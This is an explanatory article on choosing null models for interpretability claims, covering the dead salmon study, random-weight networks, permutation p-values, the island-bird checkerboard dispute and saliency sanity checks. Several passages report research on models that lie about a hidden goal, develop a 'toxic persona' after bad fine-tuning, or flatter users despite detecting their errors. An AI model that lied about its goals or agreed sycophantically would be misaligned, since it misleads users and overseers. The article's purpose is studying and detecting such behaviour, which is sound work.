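# Choosing Null Models for Mechanistic Claims About Trained Neural Networks

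## Null models and the claims they test

Mechanistic interpretability studies what information a trained neural network holds at each stage of its computation and which of its parts carry out each step. AI safety researchers want this knowledge because a model's words are weak evidence about the model. A model that lies about its goals can produce the same sentence as an honest one. But interpretability methods sometimes yield impressive results where there is nothing to find. Researchers usually guard against this with a null model, which is a procedure for generating data or networks that lack the claimed effect but keep selected features of the real case. They run the same analysis on the real and null cases and compare the results.

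### A dead salmon and an untrained network

A well-known warning about such false findings comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The standard analysis divides the scanned volume into small blocks called voxels and tests each for a change in signal between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at p < 0.001, and several formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

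The null hypothesis here is that the photographs made no difference. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. A threshold of 0.001 therefore produces a false positive in about one dead voxel in a thousand, or about eight in a scan of this size. Noise also tends to be correlated between neighbouring voxels, so false positives form clusters that look like a brain region.

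The remedy is a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Bennett and colleagues tried two others. One limits the probability of any false positive in the scan, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. No voxel was significant under either, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. In a later journal article with the same title, they reported that 193 of 260 relevant 2008 studies in the journal *NeuroImage* had corrected for multiple comparisons, compared with 9 of 42 at one conference poster session.

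The counterpart in AI uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns each word or word fragment of a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes its lists. They start out random, training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same for every text. The activations are the numbers a layer produces for a particular text.

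*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested BERT with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they found the main axes along which these averages varied and checked whether a sentence's position on each axis correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some of the correlations passed at p < 0.05, even though the network had learned nothing about sentiment.

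About one test in twenty will pass at that threshold by chance, so correcting for multiple comparisons removes this case, as it removed the salmon's voxels. The correction does not remove the harder cases in the same paper, where an analysis recovers a property from a trained network far better than guessing would, but does about as well on a network with random weights. A random network still carries its input forward in scrambled form, so the analysis may be picking up what was already in the text.

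### Four kinds of claim

A layer's activation for one word is typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many claims about what a network represents are claims about positions and directions in this space.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. The most common kind is linear: it takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect statements that a model makes while believing them false. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal. One of them had the goal and was lying, and the other was telling the truth. A probe more elaborate than the linear kind separated the two sets of activations with an AUC of 99.5%. (AUC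 is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest denial, so guessing gives 50%.)

Such high scores don't establish what the probe reads. Earlier linear probes for deception also scored well, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an ambiguity that arises when researchers fit a probe only on contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In every such example, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so the probe may have learned to read either one, and its accuracy on similar examples doesn't show which. Hollinsworth and colleagues included lies in their training data, so they don't face the problem in this form, but anyone who wants to use a probe as a lie detector still has to rule out related ambiguities.

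A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents or features, and try to interpret each one from the texts that activate it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied an SAE with 2.1 million latents to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wanted to know why a model trained further on only bad advice or insecure code starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ranked the latents by how much their activity rose after this training, kept the top 1,000, and tested each by adding its direction to the model's activations, which left ten. Adding the strongest, which they named "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the badly trained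 models. The rise in its activity also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error.

A search through 2.1 million candidate latents can turn up some that separate the models by chance, much as an fMRI analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents on nine of the misaligned models, so a clean separation on those nine is partly a result of the selection. However, they found that a single misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant latents, and their experiments with adding and subtracting latent directions provide a different kind of evidence from the ranking.

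Those experiments are examples of steering, in which researchers add a vector, called a steering direction, to a network's activations to change its behaviour. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, away from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The average sycophancy score, as judged by another language model, fell from 80.2 to 38.7. They warn that this drop does not show that the model produces its sycophancy along this direction, because a direction that changes behaviour when added to the activations need not be the one the model uses without steering. They also took a sycophantic run and replaced only its component along the direction with the value from a matched non-sycophantic run, which accounted for less than a third of the natural difference in behaviour.

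A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for one among attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Pandey ranked the 208 heads of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B by how strongly each responded to the difference between a user's right and wrong opinions, then ranked them again by how strongly each responded to the difference between true and false statements. The top 15 heads on the two lists had 13 in common. Silencing the shared heads raised the model's rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model detects the user's error and agrees anyway. This matters for safety because a model that detects errors has an internal signal that developers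 could monitor.

### What a null model is, and what it is not

Two random sets of 15 heads from a pool of 208 would share about one on average (15 × 15 / 208 ≈ 1.1), far fewer than the observed 13 out of 15. This chance baseline is easy to beat because some heads are active in almost every task. When Pandey tried a comparison task that required no judgment of correctness, the overlap fell to 5. So a good part of the gap between 1 and 13 has nothing to do with lying or sycophancy, and comparing 13 with 5 is more informative.

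A null model goes further than a baseline figure by generating whole cases and putting them through the same analysis as the real one. One of Pandey's null models shuffles the heads within each layer. This preserves any tendency of important heads to occur at certain depths but removes the match between particular heads on the two lists.

The test statistic is the number that researchers compare between the real case and the null cases, here the count of shared heads. The null hypothesis is that the observed result is no more extreme than the null model would produce. Researchers reject it when the real value is extreme enough compared with the null values. Failing to reject it does not prove it true, since a small or noisy study will often fail to detect an effect that exists.

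A Type I error, or false positive, is rejecting the null hypothesis when the claimed effect is absent, as with the salmon's 16 voxels. A Type II error, or false negative, is keeping the null hypothesis when the effect is present. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that is present, or one minus the Type II error rate. Guarding against one error usually makes the other more likely. Bennett and colleagues note that the Bonferroni correction can be too strict for brain scans, where neighbouring voxels are far from independent, and that it then eliminates valid results. They suspect that fear of losing power kept so many of their colleagues from correcting at all. In alignment work, a Type I error might mean relying on a lie detector that responds to something other than lying, and a Type II error might mean discarding one that works.

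A null model also differs from an experimental control. Zhang (2020), in *The use and limitations of null-model-based hypothesis testing*, explains the difference with a drug trial. To test a blood-pressure drug, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo. Both groups consist of real patients, and the drug is the only systematic difference between them. The term "null model" comes from fields such as ecology, where researchers often cannot arrange such a comparison and must use a simulation in place of the placebo group. The simulation leaves out the factor under test, but it may well leave out other factors too. Zhang describes a trial with a similar flaw, in which the treatment group also takes a second drug, so researchers cannot tell what effect the first one had.

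Networks are easier to experiment on than ecosystems because a researcher can run a network as often as she likes, overwrite any activation, or retrain the same design from scratch. But a network with random weights is a poor control for a probe meant to detect lying. It lacks not only a representation of lying but also grammar, facts, and everything else learned in training, and any of these differences could explain why the probe does better on the trained network.

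### Counting null results

A drug trial has many patients on each side. A test with a null model often has a single observed number on one side and a crowd of simulated numbers on the other, so the p-value comes from counting. The researcher generates $B$ null cases, runs the analysis on each, and counts the cases whose test statistic is at least as large as the observed one. Calling that count $b$, the Monte Carlo p-value is

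$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

The added ones count the observed result along with the $B$ null results. Suppose the null hypothesis is strictly true, meaning that the real network's number comes from the same distribution as the null numbers. Then, ties aside, the real network's number is equally likely to have any rank among the $B + 1$ numbers, so $b$ takes each value from 0 to $B$ with probability $1/(B + 1)$.

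With $B = 20$ null cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. It occurs when the real network beats all 20, which has probability 1/21 under the null hypothesis. If one null case ties or beats the real network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

Many people report $b/B$ instead of $(b+1)/(B+1)$. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed that this inflates the Type I error rate. With $B = 20$ and a threshold of 0.05, using $b/B$ rejects the null hypothesis when $b$ is 0 or 1, since 1/20 is exactly 0.05. Each of those outcomes has probability 1/21 under the null, so the true Type I error rate is 2/21, nearly double the nominal 5%.

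The shortcut can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which stays zero after any correction for multiple comparisons. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles for each, where about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect. By the same arithmetic, a dictionary of 2.1 million SAE latents would give about 2,100 false discoveries, each with a p-value of zero.

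Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value keeps the test's Type I error rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of null cases $B$. A larger $B$ gives finer resolution and more power. With 100 null cases, the smallest possible p is about 0.0099. Resolution starts to matter when there are several tests. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately and applies the Bonferroni correction needs p at or below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 null cases per layer.

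This arithmetic is the same however the researcher made the null cases, but that choice determines what a small p-value means. For a deception probe, she could randomize all the network's weights, or she could leave the trained network alone and shuffle the labels that mark each training example as honest or deceptive. Both procedures yield a valid p-value. The first tests whether the probe scores higher than it would on an untrained network of the same design, and the second tests whether it scores higher than it could with meaningless labels. Neither tests quite the claim that the model represents its own lying. A null model's preserved structure is the set of features it holds fixed while randomizing the rest, and the researcher has to choose it before she counts anything.

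## What a null should hold fixed, and the ecologists' dispute over island birds

Since the 1970s, ecologists have argued over whether bird species near New Guinea keep each other off islands by competing for resources. Nobody can rerun the settlement of the islands without competition, so the answer came to depend on a null model, and the two sides could not agree on what it should hold fixed.

### Birds that never share an island

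Mackinlay's cuckoo-dove and the bar-tailed cuckoo-dove are closely related birds with similar habits and overlapping ranges. Yet no island in the Bismarck Archipelago, off New Guinea, has a breeding population of both. Jared Diamond described such pairs in 1975 and called the pattern a checkerboard distribution, because the two species alternate across the islands like black and white squares. Zhang recounts that Diamond attributed the pattern to competition for limited resources.

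Two species can also fail to share an island by chance. If two birds each settle on 5 of 41 islands at random, they share no island about half the time. *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions* (Connor, Collins and Simberloff, 2013), a late paper in the dispute, uses Bismarck data covering 150 species on 41 islands. Those species form 11,175 pairs, so chance alone should produce many pairs that share no island.

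Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff had made this point against Diamond in 1979. They argued that before crediting competition, an ecologist must first reject the null hypothesis that species colonized the islands randomly and independently of one another. They wrote an archipelago as a matrix with a row for each species and a column for each island, putting 1 where the species is present and 0 where it is absent. Their null model shuffles the 1s under three constraints:

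- **Island totals.** Each island keeps its observed number of species.
- **Species totals.** Each species keeps its observed number of islands.
- **Richness ranges.** A species can go only to islands whose number of species falls within the range where it really occurs. A bird seen only on islands with 10 to 30 species cannot move to one with 80.

The constraints account for the fact that some islands support more species than others, some birds are more widespread than others, and some birds live only on species-poor islands. An ecologist who ignored these differences might mistake their consequences for effects of competition. Connor and Simberloff counted the pairs of species that never share an island, in both the real and shuffled matrices, and concluded that many of Diamond's patterns could arise without competition.

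### Shuffling a small archipelago

Zhang illustrates the matrix with three species and four islands. Species a lives on islands A and C, species b on A and D, and species c on B and D. Only a and c form a checkerboard pair, because a and b share island A, and b and c share island D.

To shuffle the matrix without changing its totals, Connor and Simberloff used a swap algorithm. It finds two species and two islands where each species occupies one of the islands and neither occupies the other's, and then exchanges their places. Here a lives on A but not B, and c lives on B but not A, so they can trade:

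| | A | B | C | D | Species total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Island total | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |

All the totals stay the same, but species a now lives only on islands B and C and shares neither with another species. The number of checkerboard pairs has risen from one to two.

This archipelago is small enough to work out every matrix with the same totals. Islands A and D hold two species each, so each lacks one. Suppose they lack the same species. It must then live on B and C to reach its total of two, and it meets nobody, which gives two checkerboard pairs. There are three such matrices, one for each species. Suppose instead that A and D lack different species. There are six ways to choose them and two ways to place them on B and C, which makes 12 matrices. In each of these, the two chosen species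 never meet, but the remaining species lives on both A and D and meets both, so there is one checkerboard pair. The mean over all 15 matrices is

$$\frac{12 \times 1 + 3 \times 2}{15} = 1.2$$

If we fix only the species totals and let the island totals vary, each species can occupy any two of the four islands. That gives 6 choices per species and 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 matrices. Any two species have a 1/6 probability of sharing no island, and there are three pairs, so the mean number of pairs that share no island is 0.5.

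The observed count of 1 is twice the expectation with only species totals fixed, but below the expectation with both totals fixed. The expectations differ because fixing the island totals limits B and C to one species each, so species can occur together only on A and D. Neither null model gives a significant result. With only species totals fixed, 90 of the 216 matrices have at least one checkerboard pair, so p is about 0.42. With both totals fixed, every matrix has at least one, so p is 1. Even two checkerboard pairs would then give p = 3/15, or 0.2, so a test for an excess at the 0.05 level has no power in an archipelago this small.

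Adding the richness ranges restricts the null further. Species b occurs only on the two islands that hold two species, so it has to stay on A and D. That leaves one place on each of the four islands. Species a and c can divide these places in six ways, and they never share an island in any of them.

| Held fixed | Possible matrices | Mean checkerboard pairs | Matrices in which a and c never meet |
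|---|---|---|---|
| Species totals | 216 | 0.50 | 17% |
| Species totals and island totals | 15 | 1.20 | 40% |
| Both totals and richness ranges | 6 | 1.33 | 100% |

Even if competition kept species a and c apart, no analysis using all three constraints could detect it, because the two species never share an island in any null matrix.

Real archipelagoes have far too many possible matrices to list, so ecologists sample them by making a long series of random swaps. If the program always makes one of the available swaps at random, the sample is biased towards matrices with more available swaps. In the example with both totals fixed, a matrix with one checkerboard pair has 6 available swaps, and a matrix with two has 8. Matrices with two pairs are 20% of the total but will make up 25% of the sample in the long run, so the estimated mean will be 1.25 instead of 1.2. Connor and colleagues used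 a later correction, the trial-swap, which picks two species and two islands at random and counts the current matrix again if no swap is possible between them. In the long run, this samples all matrices equally often.

### The objections of Diamond and Gilpin

Diamond and Michael Gilpin answered in 1982 with seven criticisms of the null model. Zhang singles out two as the most discussed.

One point of dispute is which pairs of species to count. Competition is most likely within a guild, a group of species that use the same resources in similar ways. Connor and Simberloff had counted pairs across whole faunas, where most species have little reason to compete. Any excess of checkerboards within guilds would be masked by the many irrelevant pairs, which ecologists call the dilution effect.

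The Bismarck counts that Connor and colleagues later published show how large this effect can be. Only 102 of the 11,175 pairs are congeneric (two species of the same genus). Of these, 27 (26%) never share an island, compared with 13% of the other pairs. At the lower rate, about 14 congeneric pairs would never share an island, so the excess is about 13, which is less than 1% of the 1,511 pairs in the whole fauna that never share one. A doubling among close relatives can therefore be almost invisible in a count of the whole fauna. The raw percentages are not evidence of competition, however, because they are not adjusted for how many islands each species occupies.

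The other objection is about the constraints. Diamond and Gilpin required a null model to exclude the factor under test and include every other factor that matters. They argued that competition strongly influences both how many islands and which kinds of island a species occupies. Connor and Simberloff took both from the observed archipelago, so their null model may already contain the effects of competition. Suppose a competing species has driven a bird from 10 of the 20 islands where it could live. The bird now occupies 10 islands, and it will occupy 10 in every null matrix too.

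Island totals can hide competition in the same way. Diamond and Gilpin objected that the method could not recognize a checkerboard, the extreme case of what competition would produce. Two species might occupy ten islands, with exactly one species on each. If the null model keeps one species on every island, the two species never share an island in any null matrix, so a perfect checkerboard looks like chance.

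The dilution problem is easy to fix by counting only related species. Hidden competition is much harder to remove, because a null model has to take some of its structure from the data. Zhang notes that the objection, if correct, applies to null models throughout this area of ecology.

How much competition a constraint hides is partly an empirical question, though, and Gotelli and McCabe (2002) provide some evidence in *Species Co-occurrence*. They collected 96 published matrices for birds, mammals, plants, ants and other groups, and made 1,000 null matrices for each by swapping, with species totals and island (or site) totals fixed. On average, the number of checkerboard pairs in a real matrix was 1.25 null standard deviations above the null mean.

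A less strict statistic, the C-score, gave a larger average of 2.63. For each pair of species, it multiplies the number of sites where the first occurs without the second by the number where the second occurs without the first, then averages these products over all pairs. Two species can raise the score even if they share some sites.

Fixing both totals therefore does not always hide the pattern. But Gotelli and McCabe did not impose richness ranges, the constraint that made detection impossible in the small example. They also caution that competition is only one possible cause of the pattern. Two species may stay apart because they need different habitats, or because they evolved in different places and never spread into each other's territory.

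### Narcissus and Jack Horner

Colwell and Winkler (1984), in *A null model for null models in biogeography*, gave the hidden-competition problem its usual name, the Narcissus effect. If an ecologist builds a null model from communities that competition has already shaped, the null data also contain the effects of competition, so they resemble the real data and the test detects no difference. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, classifies this as a tendency towards Type II errors. Weiher and colleagues (1998) report that some null models built so much biology into their assumptions that a significant result became very unlikely.

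The opposite problem, which Wilson (1995) named the Jack Horner effect in *Null models for assembly rules*, occurs when the null model leaves out some ordinary feature of the data. The real data differ from the null data because of that feature, but the ecologist attributes the difference to competition. The name comes from the nursery-rhyme boy who pulls a plum out of a pie and congratulates himself. Gotelli classifies the effect as a tendency towards Type I errors.

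The small archipelago can produce this error too. If chance alone fills many such archipelagoes, always with the same species totals and island totals, they will average 1.2 checkerboard pairs. An ecologist who fixes only the species totals will expect 0.5 and, given enough archipelagoes, will reject the null hypothesis with great confidence, even though the difference arises only because some islands hold fewer species than others.

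Wilson's subtitle calls the Jack Horner effect "more insidious than the Narcissus effect". It is easier to overlook, because a researcher who expects to find competition has little reason to look for faults in a test that finds it.

According to Gotelli, the null hypothesis in these tests is that a community's structure is random with respect to the mechanism under test. It is often misread as the claim that the community has no structure, but the null model can include as much other structure as the data and the biology justify. Deciding what to include is difficult because nobody can tell from a species total how much competition affected it. But ecologists can make artificial matrices with and without a known pattern and count how often a given null model errs, as Gotelli did for nine null models.

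### Concessions and new constraints

Connor and Simberloff eventually accepted the dilution objection. In their 2013 paper with Collins, they looked for competition only among congeneric species and members of the same guild. They also took part of the blame for decades of confusion, which arose because a matrix of 1s and 0s doesn't record where the islands are. Diamond had originally required the two species' islands to be interspersed, like the squares of a checkerboard, but a matrix cannot distinguish that arrangement from one in which one species lives only in the north and the other only in the south.

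The paper therefore defined a "true checkerboard" more strictly, as a pair of species that never share an island, both occur in at least one of the same island groups, and have ranges that overlap more than expected. Connor and colleagues measured each species' range by drawing the smallest convex outline around all the islands where it lives. For each pair, they divided the area shared by the two outlines by the total area the outlines cover, then adjusted for differences in range size.

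They also changed the null model. For the Bismarcks and the Solomon Islands, they allowed a species to move only within the island groups where it really occurs, because water barriers between the groups limit dispersal. The groups came from a 2001 book that Diamond wrote with Ernst Mayr. The constraint prevents the null model from placing birds on islands they may be unable to reach, but it could also build effects of competition into the null model. If a competitor had kept a species out of a second island group, every null matrix would exclude the species from that group too.

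In the Bismarcks, 17 of the 27 congeneric pairs that never share an island have ranges that don't overlap at all. Only two pairs of related species had more overlap than the null average, and neither difference was significant, even at the lenient threshold of 0.2 that Connor and colleagues chose to avoid missing real cases. In the Solomons, 19 of 23 congeneric pairs were excluded because the two species live in different island groups, and none of the other four had more overlap than expected. Vanuatu, the third archipelago, had no congeneric pairs that never share an island.

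Unrelated species produced more true checkerboards than related ones. In the Solomons, 60 pairs from different genera had more overlap than expected, and the excess was statistically significant for 20 of them. If unrelated birds seldom compete, as Diamond and Gilpin had argued, something other than competition must produce most true checkerboards.

The test had limited power, which weakens the evidence from the absence of related pairs. Connor and colleagues estimated that they had a 54% chance of detecting an effect of one congeneric true checkerboard in the Bismarcks, and a 69% chance with two. They accept that one or two may exist there. But only ten congeneric pairs in the Bismarcks and four in the Solomons remained as candidates, so they think it unlikely that they missed a widespread pattern.

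Connor and colleagues also compared how the number of shared islands varies with range overlap in related and unrelated pairs. In each archipelago, at least 97% of the null matrices showed a larger difference between the two kinds of pair than the real matrix did. They interpreted this as evidence that the same processes shape both. However, if the null model described the archipelagoes well, a difference this small would occur at most about 3% of the time. It occurred in all three, so the null matrices may differ from the real ones in some other respect.

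Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm (2011) had already objected to an earlier round of this work in *Response to Collins et al. (2011)*. They said that their opponents had ignored over 80% of the available data and generated far too few null matrices, and that correcting these faults would have strengthened the case for competition. The 2013 analysis covered more archipelagoes, with 1,000 null matrices for each, and still found almost no true checkerboards among related birds.

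Diamond, Pimm and Sanderson (2015) raised three further objections in a comment on the 2013 paper, also titled *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*. They said that Connor and colleagues should have compared the species' entire ranges instead of analysing each archipelago separately, had published no maps of the ranges, and had ignored records of vagrants, which are birds that turn up on islands where their species does not breed. These records show that a species can reach an island, so distance alone does not explain its absence.

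Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2015) admitted in their published reply that they had left out vagrants. But they pointed out that a species can reach an island and fail to settle for many reasons besides competition, such as predators, unsuitable habitat or too few arrivals. They answered the point about entire ranges by saying that Diamond himself had established the custom of studying one archipelago at a time, and that the comment contained only one example, judged by looking at a map.

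That example was the pair of cuckoo-doves Diamond presented in 1975. In the 2013 analysis, the doves occurred in the same island group but never shared an island, and their ranges did not overlap significantly more than expected. Connor and colleagues doubted that using the birds' entire ranges would change this, but neither side had done the calculation.

The two sides had moved closer on method than this exchange suggests. Both now agreed that ecologists should look at related species and that the islands those species occupy must be interspersed. Connor and colleagues argued in 2013 that any competition between the birds has little effect on which islands they occupy. They did not conclude that the birds do not compete, and they held that only field observations and experiments can show which species compete.

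### What each constraint costs

Each constraint on the null model in this dispute rules out a rival explanation for the pattern, but it may also include in the null model part of the effect that the ecologists wanted to detect.

| Held fixed | Rival explanation it removes | How it could hide competition |
|---|---|---|
| Species per island | Some islands support more species | Competition may limit how many species an island supports |
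| Islands per species | Some species are more widespread | A rival may have confined a species to a few islands |
| Richness range | Some species suit only species-poor or species-rich islands | Rivals may have driven a species off the richer islands |
| Island groups | Barriers keep species from spreading | A rival may have kept a species out of a second group |

Adding constraints therefore protects against the Jack Horner effect at the risk of the Narcissus effect, so it doesn't always make a test more rigorous. The right balance depends on which rival explanations are plausible. Gotelli concludes that there is no single correct null model. Colwell and Winkler, quoted by McClain and colleagues (2007), similarly argue that these tests compare real data with "patterns generated by a particular model of the world", not with randomness in general.

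A researcher can learn more by running several null models, from loose to strict, and noting where the effect disappears. Suppose an excess of checkerboards is significant with both totals fixed but vanishes when she adds richness ranges. Then either the birds' preferences for certain kinds of island explain the excess, or competition produced those apparent preferences and the new constraint has hidden its effect. Shuffling the same matrix more won't show which explanation is right. She needs evidence from outside the matrix, such as an experiment that removes one species of a pair from an island and records whether the other moves in.

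The same problem arises with neural networks. A null model for a deception probe could keep the sizes of the trained weights and scramble their arrangement. This would test whether weights of those sizes are enough to make a probe score well. But the sizes come from the same training that produced any representation of deception in the network, so the null may retain some of what the researcher is looking for.

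## Networks with random weights

Full reinitialization is a null model that keeps a network's architecture (the number, size and wiring of its layers) and its inputs, but replaces every learned weight with a random one, drawn from a distribution like the one training started from. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on each random network. If she trained probes on all the layers of the real network and reported the best one, she must also pick the best layer of each random network. Otherwise the real result benefits from a selection step that the null results lack.

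A language model that keeps its trained embeddings is only partly random, even if every other weight is randomized. The embeddings are weights too: they are the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each word before its first layer. *No Training Required* (2019) put random sentence encoders on top of pretrained word embeddings, and these performed well enough to suggest that trained encoders also owe much of their power to the embeddings.

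One random network is not enough for a test, because with a single null case the smallest possible p-value is (1 + 0)/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Random networks also differ from each other. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared models pretrained on brain-wave recordings with random versions of the same models. Two random draws differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. On a sleep-staging task, the one large gain from pretraining was 0.135, and three of the six models did no better than their random versions.

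A single draw can still be informative when the gap between the trained and random networks is wide. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for small groups of dimensions that respond to one category of words. The AUCs were 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on one random version of each. That difference is probably not due to luck, but computing a p-value would require more draws.

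### The argument and its premises

The case for this null model usually goes as follows:

1. If a method measures what a network has learned, its results depend on what training put into the weights.
2. A network with random weights has had no training.
3. So if the method gives similar results for a random network and a trained one, it is not measuring what the trained network learned.

The first premise is nearly a definition, but it covers only claims about learning. Many interpretability claims are not about learning. For example, "This layer contains information about sentiment" can be true of an untrained network.

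The second premise is true, but it doesn't mean that a random network has no structure. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) fed random sequences to small untrained versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 and recorded which token (word or word fragment) each one predicted next. A network without structure would predict every token in the vocabulary about equally often, but the most frequently predicted token came up 58.5 times as often as the random baseline. An architecture can also have useful abilities built in. If a network with random weights can already detect edges in an image, a researcher who tests whether a trained network detects edges will find no difference from the null, which is another example of the Narcissus effect.

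The conclusion depends on what counts as "similar", which researchers have to define numerically. Different results for the two networks also don't show that a method works, because a worthless method that returned new random noise on every run would produce them too.

### Saliency maps from untrained networks

The argument became well known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it matters to the classifier's decision. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for the chosen class changes when the pixel changes slightly. The workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights produce maps much like those of trained networks, both visually and by numerical measures.

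Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in a note on the same workshop paper, traced part of this finding to how the paper measured similarity. They examined integrated gradients, which averages the gradients as the image fades in from black, then multiplies the result by each pixel's brightness. A black pixel scores zero whatever the network's weights are, and about 80% of the pixels are black in a typical image from the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. The workshop paper ignored the signs of the scores and correlated the pixels' ranks. Shared zeros automatically raise that correlation. Even when only half the entries are shared zeros, two otherwise random maps correlate at more than 0.8.

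When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps dropped to about 0.4. Chance would produce about the same correlation, because both maps are multiplied by the brightness of the same image. Two maps made by multiplying one image by unrelated random numbers have an average correlation of 0.424. With all the pixels included and the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero.

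Later that year, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published an expanded study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reported correlations both with and without signs. They mainly tested Inception v3, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs. They randomized its weights in 17 steps, starting at the output and working down until the whole network was random, and compared the map at each step with the original. They also randomized each layer on its own, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing.

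Gradient maps changed as the weights did, and so did maps from GradCAM, which scores broader regions using the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, did not change however much of the network was random. Neither did maps from a combination of Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, but the signed correlation went to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

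Adebayo and colleagues compared the methods that failed to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using a trained model. They showed how a network with random weights can do the same. In their example, a single layer slides one 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative outputs to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it give a positive output. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, and so does the gradient. If the image shows a bird, the gradients outline it, and a person who expects the classifier to look at the bird will take the outline as confirmation.

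### How the saliency test can mislead

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method can fail this test because of the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network that preserves the shape of its input may well produce a map that highlights the digit too. The two maps then agree even if the method is sound.

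To separate the two cases, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps highlighted both halves for a random network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. This was true of both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient.

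One such case is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, though the evidence consists of example maps that readers judge by eye. But on an ordinary photograph of a single object, a Guided Backpropagation map can still look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so the map is poor evidence of what the network learned. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to tell good methods from bad, since both methods pass once the task is right.

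Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that gave contradictory results for Guided Backpropagation. It did worse than gradient methods when they randomized the network, but better when they blurred the regions each map marked as important and measured how far the classifier's score fell. They found two reasons the randomization test might be flawed.

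One is the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues had used several, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2 m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{k_2 + 2c}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ is the mean score in a patch, $v$ is the variance, $c$ is the covariance between the two maps, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor becomes $k_2/(k_2 + v_A + v_B)$, which is close to zero when the variances are much larger than $k_2$. Lower similarity counts as a better result on this test, so noise scores almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient methods have an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the classifier.

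The other reason is the order of randomization. When a researcher starts at the output, the lower layers stay trained until the last steps. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whatever its weights are. A faithful map should then keep scoring the lake near zero. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, and the class scores before and after still correlated, so a faithful map should change little. This objection applies to the intermediate steps, not to the comparison with a completely random network.

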